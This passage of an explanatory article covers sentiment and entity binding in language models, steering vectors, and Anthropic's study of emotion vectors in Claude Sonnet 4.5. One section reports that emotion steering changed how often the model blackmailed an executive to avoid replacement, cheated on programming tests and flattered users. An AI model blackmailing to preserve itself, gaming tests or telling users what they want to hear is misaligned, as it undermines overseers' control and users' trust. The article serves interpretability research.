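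Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the above-chance accuracy. Removing it everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points, so commas account for nearly half of the full loss, even though the researchers had not picked reviews whose commas came at the end of an opinion. Commas account for only about a quarter of the effect on the logit difference, which fell by 18% when they removed the direction at commas and by 71% when they removed it everywhere. The two measures can differ because accuracy changes only when an answer flips, and a small change in the logit difference is enough to flip a review that was already a close call.

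A further test replaced the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation. Accuracy fell by 19 points, compared with 18 when only the sentiment direction was removed. Most of what the commas contributed to this task therefore seems to lie along that direction. The direction came from DAS, which selects for a large effect, so the comparison may slightly overstate its share.

These reviews show that the model also forms sentiment summaries at commas in ordinary text. Each review is about one film, however, so the model did not have to keep the sentiment about two entities separate. Other researchers have studied how a model finds the right summary among several, using attributes other than sentiment.

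### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave Meta's LLaMA models texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model should answer "Bangkok" when asked where Bob lives. Because the text introduces the pairing of Bob with Thailand, the model can't have learned it in training, so the activations must record it.

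Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, which they call a binding ID, and adds it as a vector to both members of the pair. With f for the part of an activation that depends on the word and b for the part that depends on the pair, the four activations are

Alice: f(Alice) + b(0)  France: f(France) + c(0)

Bob: f(Bob) + b(1)  Thailand: f(Thailand) + c(1)

The label has one form for names, b, and another for countries, c. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose label matches Bob's.

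Nobody can observe b and c directly, but their differences are easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt took the average activation at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first. The countries varied at random, so the parts that depend on the word cancelled, leaving c(1) − c(0). This is a difference of means, like the one that gives a sentiment direction, except that it separates countries in the second pair from countries in the first.

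If this is right, adding c(1) − c(0) to the activation at "France" and subtracting it from the activation at "Thailand" should make the model swap the two people's countries. In the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, accuracy on the original pairings was 99% for questions about the first person and 100% for the second. After the swap it was 0% and 3%, which means the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the labels on the names instead lowered accuracy to 0% and 1%. Swapping both should leave the original pairs intact, and accuracy did return to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

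The model also used the edited pairing in further reasoning. In a harder task, LLaMA-65b was told in the question that the person living in Paris likes one colour and the person living in Edinburgh likes another, and it had to name the colour a given person liked. It was right 73% to 79% of the time without an edit and 24% to 28% after a swap. This is close to what we would expect if the swap had made most right answers wrong and most wrong answers right.

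The label seems to be stored in the activation itself, like a tag reading "first pair", rather than determined by the token's position in the text. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing the positions that the attention mechanism assigned to the activations. When they swapped the apparent positions of the two names, the answers hardly changed.

The labels also transfer between tasks about different attributes. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels in the capitals task with labels estimated from other tasks. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. Labels from texts about favourite foods gave 80%, and labels from texts about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own labels. Labels from a task with sentence-long biographies gave 47%.

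Feng and Steinhardt found one clear exception to the use of shared labels, in a multiple-choice task with sentiment words. The prompt listed the options "Positive" and "Negative" with a letter for each, then showed a film review and asked for the letter. They used Tulu-13b, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, because LLaMA-30b could not do the task. In Tulu-13b, the activation at the end of each option already contained both the option and its letter. Copying the activations for just the last fragment of the word and the space after it from another run was enough to change the pairing. Binding a letter to the word "Negative" is different from binding a negative feeling to John, but the result shows that a model can have more than one way of binding.

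### Reading out who has what

If binding labels work this way, researchers should be able to read complete statements from the activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a method to do this and tested it on Tulu-2-13b. Each text described two people by country, occupation and favourite food.

The method first applies ordinary linear probes at every token to find the names, countries, occupations and foods. It then assigns each attribute to the name whose activation is most similar to the attribute's within a set of dimensions called the binding subspace. The method finds this subspace by erasing the labels in a text, which leaves the model at chance (50%) between two answers, and then working out which small changes to a name's activation and an attribute's activation would together restore the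 right answer. If F(x, y) is the probability of the right answer after a change x to the name and y to the attribute, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²F/∂x∂y measures how much the two changes help when combined. The strongest 50 of its 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap which name each attribute was attached to.

The method recovered all six facts from 97% of the simple template texts, 55% of the short stories GPT-3.5 rewrote from them, and 26% of the stories' Spanish translations. A measure that gives partial credit divides the number of facts in both the recovered and true sets by the number in either set. It was 0.99 for templates, 0.90 for stories and 0.78 for Spanish translations.

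With a random subspace in place of the binding subspace, the overlap on the template texts fell to 0.33. A method that found every attribute but assigned them all to the same person would also score 0.33, because three of its six statements would be right and the two sets together would contain nine different statements. Without the binding subspace, the linear probes could still detect which attributes were in the text but could no longer assign them to people.

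The binding can also stay the same when a prompt changes the answers. Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite." in front of each text. On the template texts, the overlap between the model's answers and the true facts fell from 1.00 to 0.49, but the overlap for the probes stayed at 0.99. The prompt changed the model's answers about the two people but had little effect on which attributes its activations assigned to them.

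The method is less reliable when a text is about more than two people. The binding subspace came from texts about two people, and swaps within it also worked in texts about three. But the similarity score that the probes use did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

### When the list gets longer

Stories and news reports often mention more than two or three people. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that a simple label for position (first, second, third) does not explain how models retrieve answers from them. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) had earlier studied lists of objects in boxes in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Large Language Models*. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, that study found that the model retrieved answers by order in lists of seven, but order alone predicted its answers poorly.

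Their main experiment is easiest to follow with four pairs. In the original text Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text the pairs are Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, and Tim and tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the activation at the final token of the second run and put it into the first run, at a layer where the model has worked out what to look for but has not yet fetched it. The new answer then shows what the activation contained:

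- "Jam" means that it contained a position in the list. Ann is second in the second text, and the second item in the original is jam.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name Ann, since Ann loves ale in the original. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this lexical retrieval.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the answer itself, which they call reflexive retrieval.

The patched activation might have contained the answer "pie" itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, the researchers repeated the test with an answer, "cod", that did not appear in the original text. Patching at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", so the activation there held only a pointer, which had nothing to point at in the original text. Patching one layer later did make the model answer "cod", so by then the activation held the answer itself.

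With 20 groups, Gemma-2-2b relied almost entirely on position for groups at the start or end of the list. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and many others came from neighbouring groups. The model compensated with the other two kinds of retrieval, and which one it used depended on word order. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so in "Tim loves tea" the activation at "tea" can contain information about Tim, but the activation at "Tim" can't contain information about tea. To answer "What does Tim love?", the model can look for a token whose activation contains information about Tim. To answer "Who loves tea?", it needs the pointer.

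Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula in which each item's score is a broad bump around the expected position plus two sharp spikes, one for the name and one for the pointer. The formula's predictions of Gemma's answer probabilities scored 0.95 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula with position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assigning equal probability to every item. They saw the same mixture of position, name and pointer in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

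With 10,000 tokens of filler sentences added between the groups, information about position nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and retrieval by name also weakened. A model reading a long document may therefore mix up which entity an attribute in the middle belongs to, even if it registered each attribute correctly.

A language model may not store every entity's attributes at the last token, where they could all be edited together. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested for something similar, in texts where objects move between boxes. Linear probes on Llama-3.1-70B did not find the full state of all the boxes in the final token's residual stream. The model seems to retrieve what it needs from earlier tokens when a question requires it.

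None of this binding research tested feelings. Outside the multiple-choice task, Feng and Steinhardt used capitals, foods, shapes and occupations, and Feng and colleagues used countries, foods, occupations and gender. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used sentences such as "Ann loves pie", but everyone in the list loves something, so the model only has to track the food. Among these studies, only the party stories require a model to keep one person's positive attitude apart from another's negative one.

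A similar mechanism still probably handles sentiment. Labels from one kind of attribute worked for others, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe earlier evidence that models gather information about a whole group at its last entity, where attention can later use one member to find another. The comma in the party stories could work similarly. If it holds both "John" and "hates", an attention head at the repeated "John" could use the name to find the comma and retrieve the attitude. Tigges and colleagues did not test for this. Sentiment is also often spread over several words, like "hates" and "avoids", whereas the clearest binding results come from single-token attributes.

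### What the text states and what the model has learned

John and Mark have no reputation, so the model has to get their attitudes from the story. But the name of a famous politician or company may already have good or bad associations from training. These associations come from the weights, while the binding in the party stories exists only in the activations for that text.

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how models recall facts about known names. They asked whether a simple formula can take the activation at a name, s, and predict the vector the model computes for the answer, o. Their formula is

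o ≈ Ws + b,

with one matrix W and one vector b for each relation, such as the one between a company and its CEO. It did better than guessing on every relation and predicted the model's answers well on many. It failed badly for CEOs. No linear method matched the model's prediction more than 6% of the time, although the model, GPT-J, could name the right CEO for 69 companies. So the model can know a fact about a name without storing it in a way that a linear formula can read.

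Without the matrix, the formula is s + b, which adds the same vector to every name, as steering does. This version approximated the model poorly on facts like these. Sentiment may be easier to capture with a fixed vector, since "good" can be the same direction for a politician and a company, whereas every company has a different CEO.

Neither this work nor the binding studies measured a model's sentiment towards real people or organisations. One could test this by placing a known name in neutral sentences, projecting its activation onto the sentiment direction, and changing that projection to see whether the model writes about the person or organisation differently. The test would also need to separate sentiment towards the entity from sentiment towards things associated with it. For instance, a disease charity's name might score as negative because of the disease.

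The closest evidence is about gender. Feng and colleagues gave a model texts that stated the genders of two people with different occupations. The model's answers were less accurate when the text went against stereotype, as with a female CEO. The binding subspace showed the same bias, but much more weakly. Training thus seems to have affected both how the model bound gender to occupation and how it used that binding to answer. If reputations work the same way, a model that reads about a widely disliked company doing something admirable could attach the praise less firmly than it would for an unknown company.

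### Changing one entity's attribute

We can use these mechanisms to predict what happens when someone adds a sentiment vector to such a text. In "John hates parties, Mark loves parties", suppose the commas after the two clauses hold sentiment values of −1 and +1. Suppose also that when a question about John follows, attention puts a weight of 0.8 on John's comma and 0.2 on Mark's, and the reverse for Mark. The sentiment retrieved is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 for John and +0.6 for Mark. This is a large simplification, but enough to compare different edits.

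| Edit | John | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Add 2 at both commas | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Add 2 at John's comma only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Swap the binding labels | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Adding the same amount at every position raises both readings by that amount, because the attention weights sum to 1. John now seems to like parties, but Mark seems to like them even more, and the gap between their readings is still 1.2. In a real model the gap would not stay exactly the same, because the layers rescale vectors and the edit can also change the attention weights.

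Adding 2 at John's comma changes the value there from −1 to +1, so both people now like parties equally. Mark's reading also rises a little, from 0.6 to 1.0, because some of the attention for Mark goes to John's comma. In a long text, where retrieval is less precise, an edit to one entity would affect its neighbours more.

This kind of edit works only if it covers the right tokens in the right layers. In the party stories, patching the words before the comma had about half the effect of patching the whole phrase, so changing "hates" while holding the comma fixed would miss the other half. Head 12.17 attends to the comma in layer 12, so changing the comma in layer 15 is too late to affect that head, though it could still affect a later one such as 20.10. By then it may be more effective to edit the repeated "John" or "feels", which hold the attitude of the person the sentence is about.

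Swapping binding labels changes which person each sentiment is attached to without changing the sentiment vectors themselves. Feng and Steinhardt showed that this works for capitals by adding a vector at one token and subtracting it at another. This is a form of steering that uses a vector for ownership rather than content. It can only exchange attributes that are already in the text, so if John and Mark both hate parties, a swap can't make either of them enjoy one.

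To tell which of these changes an edit has made, an experimenter needs a text with at least two entities and a measurement of both. If the text is a review of one film, steering it towards the positive could make the model treat the film as better or make everything the model writes more cheerful, and the output would look much the same. If the text describes John and Mark, the experimenter can steer John's clause and check how both of them feel.

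## Emotions of characters, speakers and options in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has run an experiment like this with tasks instead of people. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a choice between two tasks and steered an emotion only at the words describing one of them, to see whether that task became more or less attractive to the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report the experiment in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, as part of a wider study of how the model represents emotions and whose emotions it represents. They take no position on whether Claude feels anything.

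### Making the emotion vectors

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant getting an eviction notice, for a total of 205,200 stories. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about desperation had to convey it through events, actions and physical sensations.

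Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Let m be the average over all the stories for one emotion and M the average over all 171 emotions. The raw vector for that emotion is

r = m − M.

This is a difference of means that compares each emotion with all the others rather than with its opposite. The stories for each emotion cover the same topics, so subtracting M also removes most of what the topics contribute.

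The raw vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and applied PCA to the activations. They then removed the top principal components, enough to explain half the variance, from each emotion vector, just as directional ablation removes a single direction from an activation. The main findings also held without this step. Most of the readings below come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

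### Emotion or vocabulary

Stories written without the word "desperate" can still contain words that usually appear near it. In one "desperate" story, a man facing arrest has lost his job and his wife has left him. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested how much vocabulary alone could explain, using static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. Averages of these vectors identified a story's emotion, even on new topics and with the emotion word banned. Directions fitted to stories did better than the static vectors for the emotion words themselves, but only by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUC. Identifying emotions from the stories is therefore weak evidence that a model represents more than word associations.

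In a stronger test, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the dose. As it rose to life-threatening levels, the activation just before Claude's reply moved towards the "afraid" vector and away from "calm". In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for more. Early layers showed no clear difference between the 1 and the 8, but in later layers the projection onto "terrified" was higher for the dangerous dose. The two messages otherwise use the same words, so the difference must come from what the dose means in context.

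The vectors also changed the output as expected. When the researchers steered Claude on the words "He feels", each vector made the matching emotion word more likely. When they asked Claude what had just happened, the steered replies did not mention events from the training stories.

### Whose emotion it is

In the Tylenol example, the user is cheerful, so the fear is not the user's. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to processing the current token or predicting what comes next. The vectors do not continuously represent the emotional state of any one person or of the assistant.

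The researchers used eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the mood one would expect in a reply. They compared emotion readings at the full stop ending the message with those at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of readings were almost unrelated (r = 0.11), and those at the colon predicted the emotions in the reply better (r = 0.87) than those at the full stop (r = 0.59). The readings had apparently shifted from the user's emotion to the assistant's within a few tokens.

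The same happens with characters. The researchers wrote 16 texts in which two people feel different emotions, each ending with a sentence that mentions both people again. At a word in that sentence such as "her", referring to a calm friend, the reading for "calm" was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. This fits the binding results, in which a model retrieves an attribute from earlier tokens when the person or thing it belongs to is mentioned again. The researchers did not trace which attention heads do this. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a similar switch when Claude writes a story. The vectors follow the character's emotions for a while and may return to Claude's at the end.

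Sofroniew and colleagues also tested directly for a persistent record of a character's emotion. They generated dialogues in which an opening paragraph gives the character's emotion, and the character then expresses it, hides it or talks about something else. A probe trained to pick the emotion out of 15 was right 39% of the time when the character discussed a neutral topic and 71% to 83% of the time in the other conditions, compared with about 7% for guessing. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues rather than a lasting record of emotion, because on ordinary documents it responded weakly and its strongest responses came from passages with little discernible emotion. They could not rule out a persistent record in some nonlinear form, or one stored in what attention reads from earlier tokens.

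If this is right, there is no single place to change a character's mood for the rest of a text. A steering vector changes the emotion in use at the tokens where it is added, and it affects the character later only if the model attends back to those tokens.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

In a conversation, the model has to handle two speakers' emotions. To separate them, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and chose each speaker's emotion at random. Averaging over all dialogues with an angry human then cancels most of what depends on the assistant's emotion, and averaging over all dialogues with an angry assistant cancels most of what depends on the human's. The researchers computed a set of vectors for each combination of whose words the model was processing and whose emotion they were averaging over.

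| | Human's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| At the human's words | present speaker | other speaker |
| At the assistant's words | other speaker | present speaker |

The two present-speaker sets were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker sets. But the vectors for the present speaker's emotions were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's. So Claude seems to have one direction for the anger of whoever is speaking and another for the anger of the other person, rather than one for the human's anger and one for the assistant's. "I" and "you" work similarly, since the people they refer to change with the speaker. Dialogues between two generic characters gave the same result. The vectors from the stories were closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker ones.

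After the greeting "Hi, Claude", steering with the present-speaker vector for "afraid" made Claude write a plea for help, while steering with the other-speaker vector made it offer reassurance. The other-speaker vector for "angry" produced an apology. That vector was closest to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosines of 0.33 to 0.36, so it seems to include part of the reaction to an angry person. Several of the steered replies were barely coherent. The random pairing may also have left some links between the speakers' emotions, since the model writing the dialogues could have portrayed some pairs of emotions more convincingly than others.

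The researchers derived another set of vectors from dialogues in which a speaker hides one emotion and displays another, hoping to capture the hidden emotion. But when they added the resulting "sad" vector for a man whose grandmother had just died, he said he was fine. Subtracting the ordinary "sad" vector instead made him say he was glad and excited. They concluded that the new vectors represent deflection, in which the situation implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express.

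### Making one option more attractive

The preference experiment used 64 activities in eight categories, from helpful tasks to unsafe ones. Claude chose between the two activities in every possible pair, presented in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. The researchers compared the logits of the answers "A" and "B" and converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Openly admitting uncertainty scored highest, at 2,885, and giving instructions for a mass-casualty attack scored lowest, at 521.

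The researchers then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors at the words describing it. Activities with higher readings for "blissful" had higher Elo scores (r = 0.71), and those with higher readings for "hostile" had lower ones (r = −0.74). These correlations do not show that the emotion influences the choice, because a request to help a stalker, for example, could sound hostile and also be unattractive for some other reason.

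To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered only the tokens describing half of the activities, in the model's middle layers, and used the other 32 activities as controls. At the steering strength they used, 0.5, the added vector was half as long as a typical activation in that layer. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity evenly matched with an unchanged opponent would win 77% of the time after a 212-point gain and 15% of the time after a 303-point loss. Across the 35 emotions tested, the size of each emotion's effect closely followed its earlier correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

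This shows that steering can change an attribute for chosen items. The two activities appear in the same prompt, and the one whose tokens received the vector gained Elo. Elo scores depend only on how activities compare with one another, so they would have stayed about the same if the vector had simply made Claude more cheerful about everything. The researchers did not have to edit any binding labels, because they could choose the item by choosing where to add the vector. The control activities may still have changed somewhat, as Mark's reading did after the edit at John's comma, but a change that affected both sides equally would not show up in relative scores.

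Steering sometimes changed which activity Claude described, as well as how attractive it seemed. The researchers asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people while they steered those words with "blissful". At a strength of 0.3, Claude called the activity delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, the strength used for the Elo results, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. So part of the 212-point gain could come from Claude misreading what some activities were.

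A strength of 0.5 also seems far outside the normal range. The highest "blissful" reading for any of the 64 unsteered activities was 0.038. If that number is a cosine, like many other readings in the study, adding a vector half as long as the activation would raise it to about 0.45, more than ten times the highest unsteered value. The steering result therefore shows how the model responds to a much larger change than the normal variation behind the correlations.

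Emotion readings correlated with preference about equally well at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

The base model, which Anthropic had not yet trained to act as an assistant, gave similar results (r = 0.87 between the correlations and the steering effects), so Claude seems to have learned most of this link between emotion and choice from ordinary text. Later training mainly changed how strongly the emotions appeared. Readings just before the reply rose for "brooding", "reflective" and "vulnerable", and fell for "playful" and "spiteful".

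### Effects on conduct

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude during longer tasks. One scenario tested whether Claude would resort to blackmail. Claude plays a company's email assistant and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for this scenario because the final version too often recognised it as a test.

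Other tasks tested for reward hacking, which here means passing a programming test by cheating. In one, Claude had to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The test lists all rose in equal steps, so a shortcut formula would pass the test but give wrong answers on other lists.

| Task and strength | Unsteered | Add "desperate" | Subtract "desperate" | Add "calm" | Subtract "calm" |
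|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, one scenario (0.05) | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating, list-summing task (0.05) | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating, seven coding tasks (0.1) | – | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

The steering strengths were 5 to 10 times lower than in the preference experiment, and a shift of 0.05 is similar in size to the differences in emotion readings among unsteered activities. These results may therefore be better evidence of how the model behaves without steering. But the researchers steered throughout the task, so the emotion was not tied to one person or option.

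Steering Claude with an emotion vector did not always make the emotion visible in its text. On the list-summing task, Claude steered with "desperate" reasoned calmly towards the shortcut, and Sofroniew and colleagues saw no clear sign of desperation in its writing. Subtracting "calm" also led it to cheat, but with outbursts in capital letters, and it openly asked whether it was supposed to cheat. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector made the reasoning sound frantic. Visible signs generally grew with the steering strength. These comparisons rest on reading transcripts rather than on a measured rate, but even one calm transcript shows that someone who reads only the text could miss an emotion vector that is affecting behaviour.

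Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effects do not depend only on whether an emotion is positive or negative. Subtracting "nervous" made blackmail more common, and Claude's reasoning showed fewer moral reservations. Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At a strength of 0.1, Claude told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage.

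Positive emotions also had drawbacks. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear), while subtracting them made it harsher. For example, one user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude suggested that the user was noticing coincidences. With "loving" added, it encouraged the belief and advised the user to paint happier scenes.

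### Replications on open models

Anthropic did not release the stories or the code, and outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations. Several researchers have repeated parts of the study on models with public weights. They have mostly reproduced the arrangement of the emotions, but not the large steering effects.

In Claude, the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most correlates with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81). The next direction correlates with arousal, or intensity (r = 0.66). Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original recipe closely on Google's Gemma 2 27B and found correlations of 0.72 and 0.67. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because it appeared only in late layers and only with the full set of emotions. The pleasantness correlation was already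 0.48 in the model's token embeddings, before any layer had run, which supports the view that part of this structure comes from vocabulary. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) also found emotions arranged by pleasantness and arousal in three other open models.

The best layer differs between models. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* that the pleasantness correlation in the small model Gemma-4-E4B peaked at 0.83 in layer 16 of 42 and then fell sharply. In Apertus-8B, the correlation was near zero for the first half of the network and later reached 0.76. The arousal correlation peaked above 0.40 in both models with stories written by Gemma, but at only about 0.2 with stories written by Apertus.

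Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the preference experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The readings replicated well, with 19 of 24 trends going in the expected direction in prompts where only a number changed. The reading for "hostile" had a correlation of −0.71 with preference, almost exactly as in Claude. But steering had the opposite effect from that in Claude. Steering with "content" lowered the steered activities' scores by 4.6 points, and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between the earlier readings and the steering effects was −0.962.

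Hong takes this strong correlation as evidence of a robust causal structure, and suggests that positive steering makes Llama reject the unsafe activities so strongly that the average falls. But effects can correlate strongly and still be small. The 4.6-point shift is under 1% of the gap between Llama's highest and lowest category averages, while Claude's 212-point shift was about 9% of the gap between its highest and lowest activities. Hong also steered only layer 21 of 32, whereas Anthropic steered several middle layers and found little effect outside them. So the reversed sign may come from steering the wrong layer rather than from a difference in how Llama uses emotion.

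The blackmail result is also uncertain in other models. *Gemotions*, a replication on a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B, found a blackmail rate of 86% without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. All three changes matched Claude's in direction, but with 100 runs per condition, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering Alibaba's Qwen with emotion vectors activated Chinese-language tokens, a side effect that Anthropic did not report for Claude.

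## How steering vectors are built, applied and made to fail

Anthropic's researchers made their emotion vectors from 205,200 stories, but a steering vector can be made from as few as two words. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, using a method they call activation addition.

### Activation addition

The method needs no training and has five steps:

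1. Write two prompts that differ in the attribute, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position.
4. Multiply the result by a coefficient.
5. Run the model on a new prompt, add the result to the activations entering the same layer, starting from the first token, and let the run continue.

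Turner and colleagues tried this on GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers. Given "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". For this pair they typically used layer 6 and a coefficient of 5.

The vector directly changes only the first token or two after the start-of-text marker, around "I". Every prompt starts with that same marker, so the subtraction gives zero there. The model predicts its first new word at "because", which the edit does not touch, so attention in the later layers has to carry the change to that position.

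The subtraction was essential. When Turner and colleagues added the "Love" activations alone, at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3, the model continued with "you're a jerk" and similar text. The activation for "Love" also encodes things unrelated to love, such as a capitalised word at the start of a text, and subtracting the activation for a similar prompt cancels much of this. They also tried to make the model shout a certain phrase whenever the word "goose" appeared, but it produced gibberish about dying. On the larger LLaMA-13B, several vectors that had worked on GPT-2-XL failed, including one for anger and one that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

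The published examples are also somewhat flattering, because the researchers tried various prompt pairs and showed the best of three completions. But in one of their larger tests, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that contained a wedding word from about 2% to over 90%.

### Many pairs, or an optimiser

One pair gives a noisy estimate, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduces the noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of one question with two possible answers, labelled (A) and (B), only one of which shows the target behaviour. The model reads the question once with each letter as the answer. If a(x, y) is the activation at the letter y after question x, the steering vector is the average over all questions of

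a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋),

where y₊ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and y₋ is the other letter. This is a difference of means. Shuffling which letter goes with the behaviour should cancel the difference between the tokens "A" and "B".

Researchers can also find the vector by optimisation. According to Turner and colleagues, Subramani and others froze a model's weights in 2022 and used gradient descent to find a vector that made the model write one particular sentence almost perfectly. Each vector requires a new search. Because the search optimises only for the effect on the output, a learned vector, like the DAS directions for sentiment, may work through a route that the model does not normally use.

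### Which text, and which token

Every method that computes a vector from activations requires choosing what text to run and where in that text to read the activations. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only this choice. They steered three instruction-following models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry, using many emoji or refusing to answer. They then asked the models unrelated questions and counted a reply as a success only if another model judged it both on target and readable.

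For the emoji target, the source text could be an instruction to use emoji followed by a question, the same text with an emoji-filled answer added, or only the answer. The researchers read either the last token or the average over all tokens. These are the success rates over all targets and models:

| Source text | Last token | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 48% | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 25% | 43% |
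| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

The worst vectors came from the answers, even though the answers are full of emoji, and the best came from the last token before an answer begins. Ye and colleagues conclude that effective vectors mostly capture what the model is about to write, rather than what the text already contains.

They tested this on 16 tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word. After "big", the model has to work out "small", but once "small" is in the text, it has finished that computation. Vectors taken from just before the answer steered far better than vectors taken from text that included it. The distinction between before and after is less clear for styles, because a model in the middle of an angry paragraph is also about to write more anger. This could explain why Anthropic's emotion vectors worked even though they came from averages over finished stories.

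Ye and colleagues also used the idea to build better vectors. To build one for dogs, they gave the model an instruction and examples about dogs, then a question and an unfinished reply ending in "with my". They recorded the activation at "my" and subtracted the activation at the same word without the instruction and examples. The difference is mostly the expectation of "dog". Averaging these differences gave a success rate of 86% in Gemma, compared with 60% when they subtracted ordinary negative examples and 29% with no subtraction. In Llama the rates were 55%, 35% and 17%. These are the best scores from a search over layers and strengths, so the rates would probably be lower if those settings were fixed in advance.

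### Layer and token positions

The layer determines how much processing has gone into the vector and how many layers remain to process it. In GPT-2-XL, the wedding vector had some effect at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and was weaker at later layers. For the more abstract theme of conspiracy theories, Turner and colleagues used layer 23. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried every layer of Llama-2-7b in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. The best layer hardly varied between behaviours, so they used layer 13 of 32 for all of them.

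A steering vector's effect can depend heavily on what the early layers compute. Turner and colleagues recorded the difference between GPT-2-XL's activations for "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 and added it there, which made the model's output abusive. Adding the difference between the two words' embeddings at layer 20 had little or no effect, and the difference recorded just before layer 2 had an intermediate effect. The full vector therefore does more than insert the word "Anger" into the text.

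Applying the vector at later token positions in the prompt strengthened its effect. But changing the last position reliably broke the syntax, perhaps because the model had no later position at which to work the change into a normal sentence. For example, "party" became one of the most likely words to follow "I went up to my friend and said".

Contrastive activation addition originally added the vector at every position after the prompt. Other studies use the same name for different procedures. Tan and colleagues added the vector only at the last position, while *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) added it at every position. The same coefficient can therefore produce quite different amounts of steering.

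### Why a large coefficient produces nonsense

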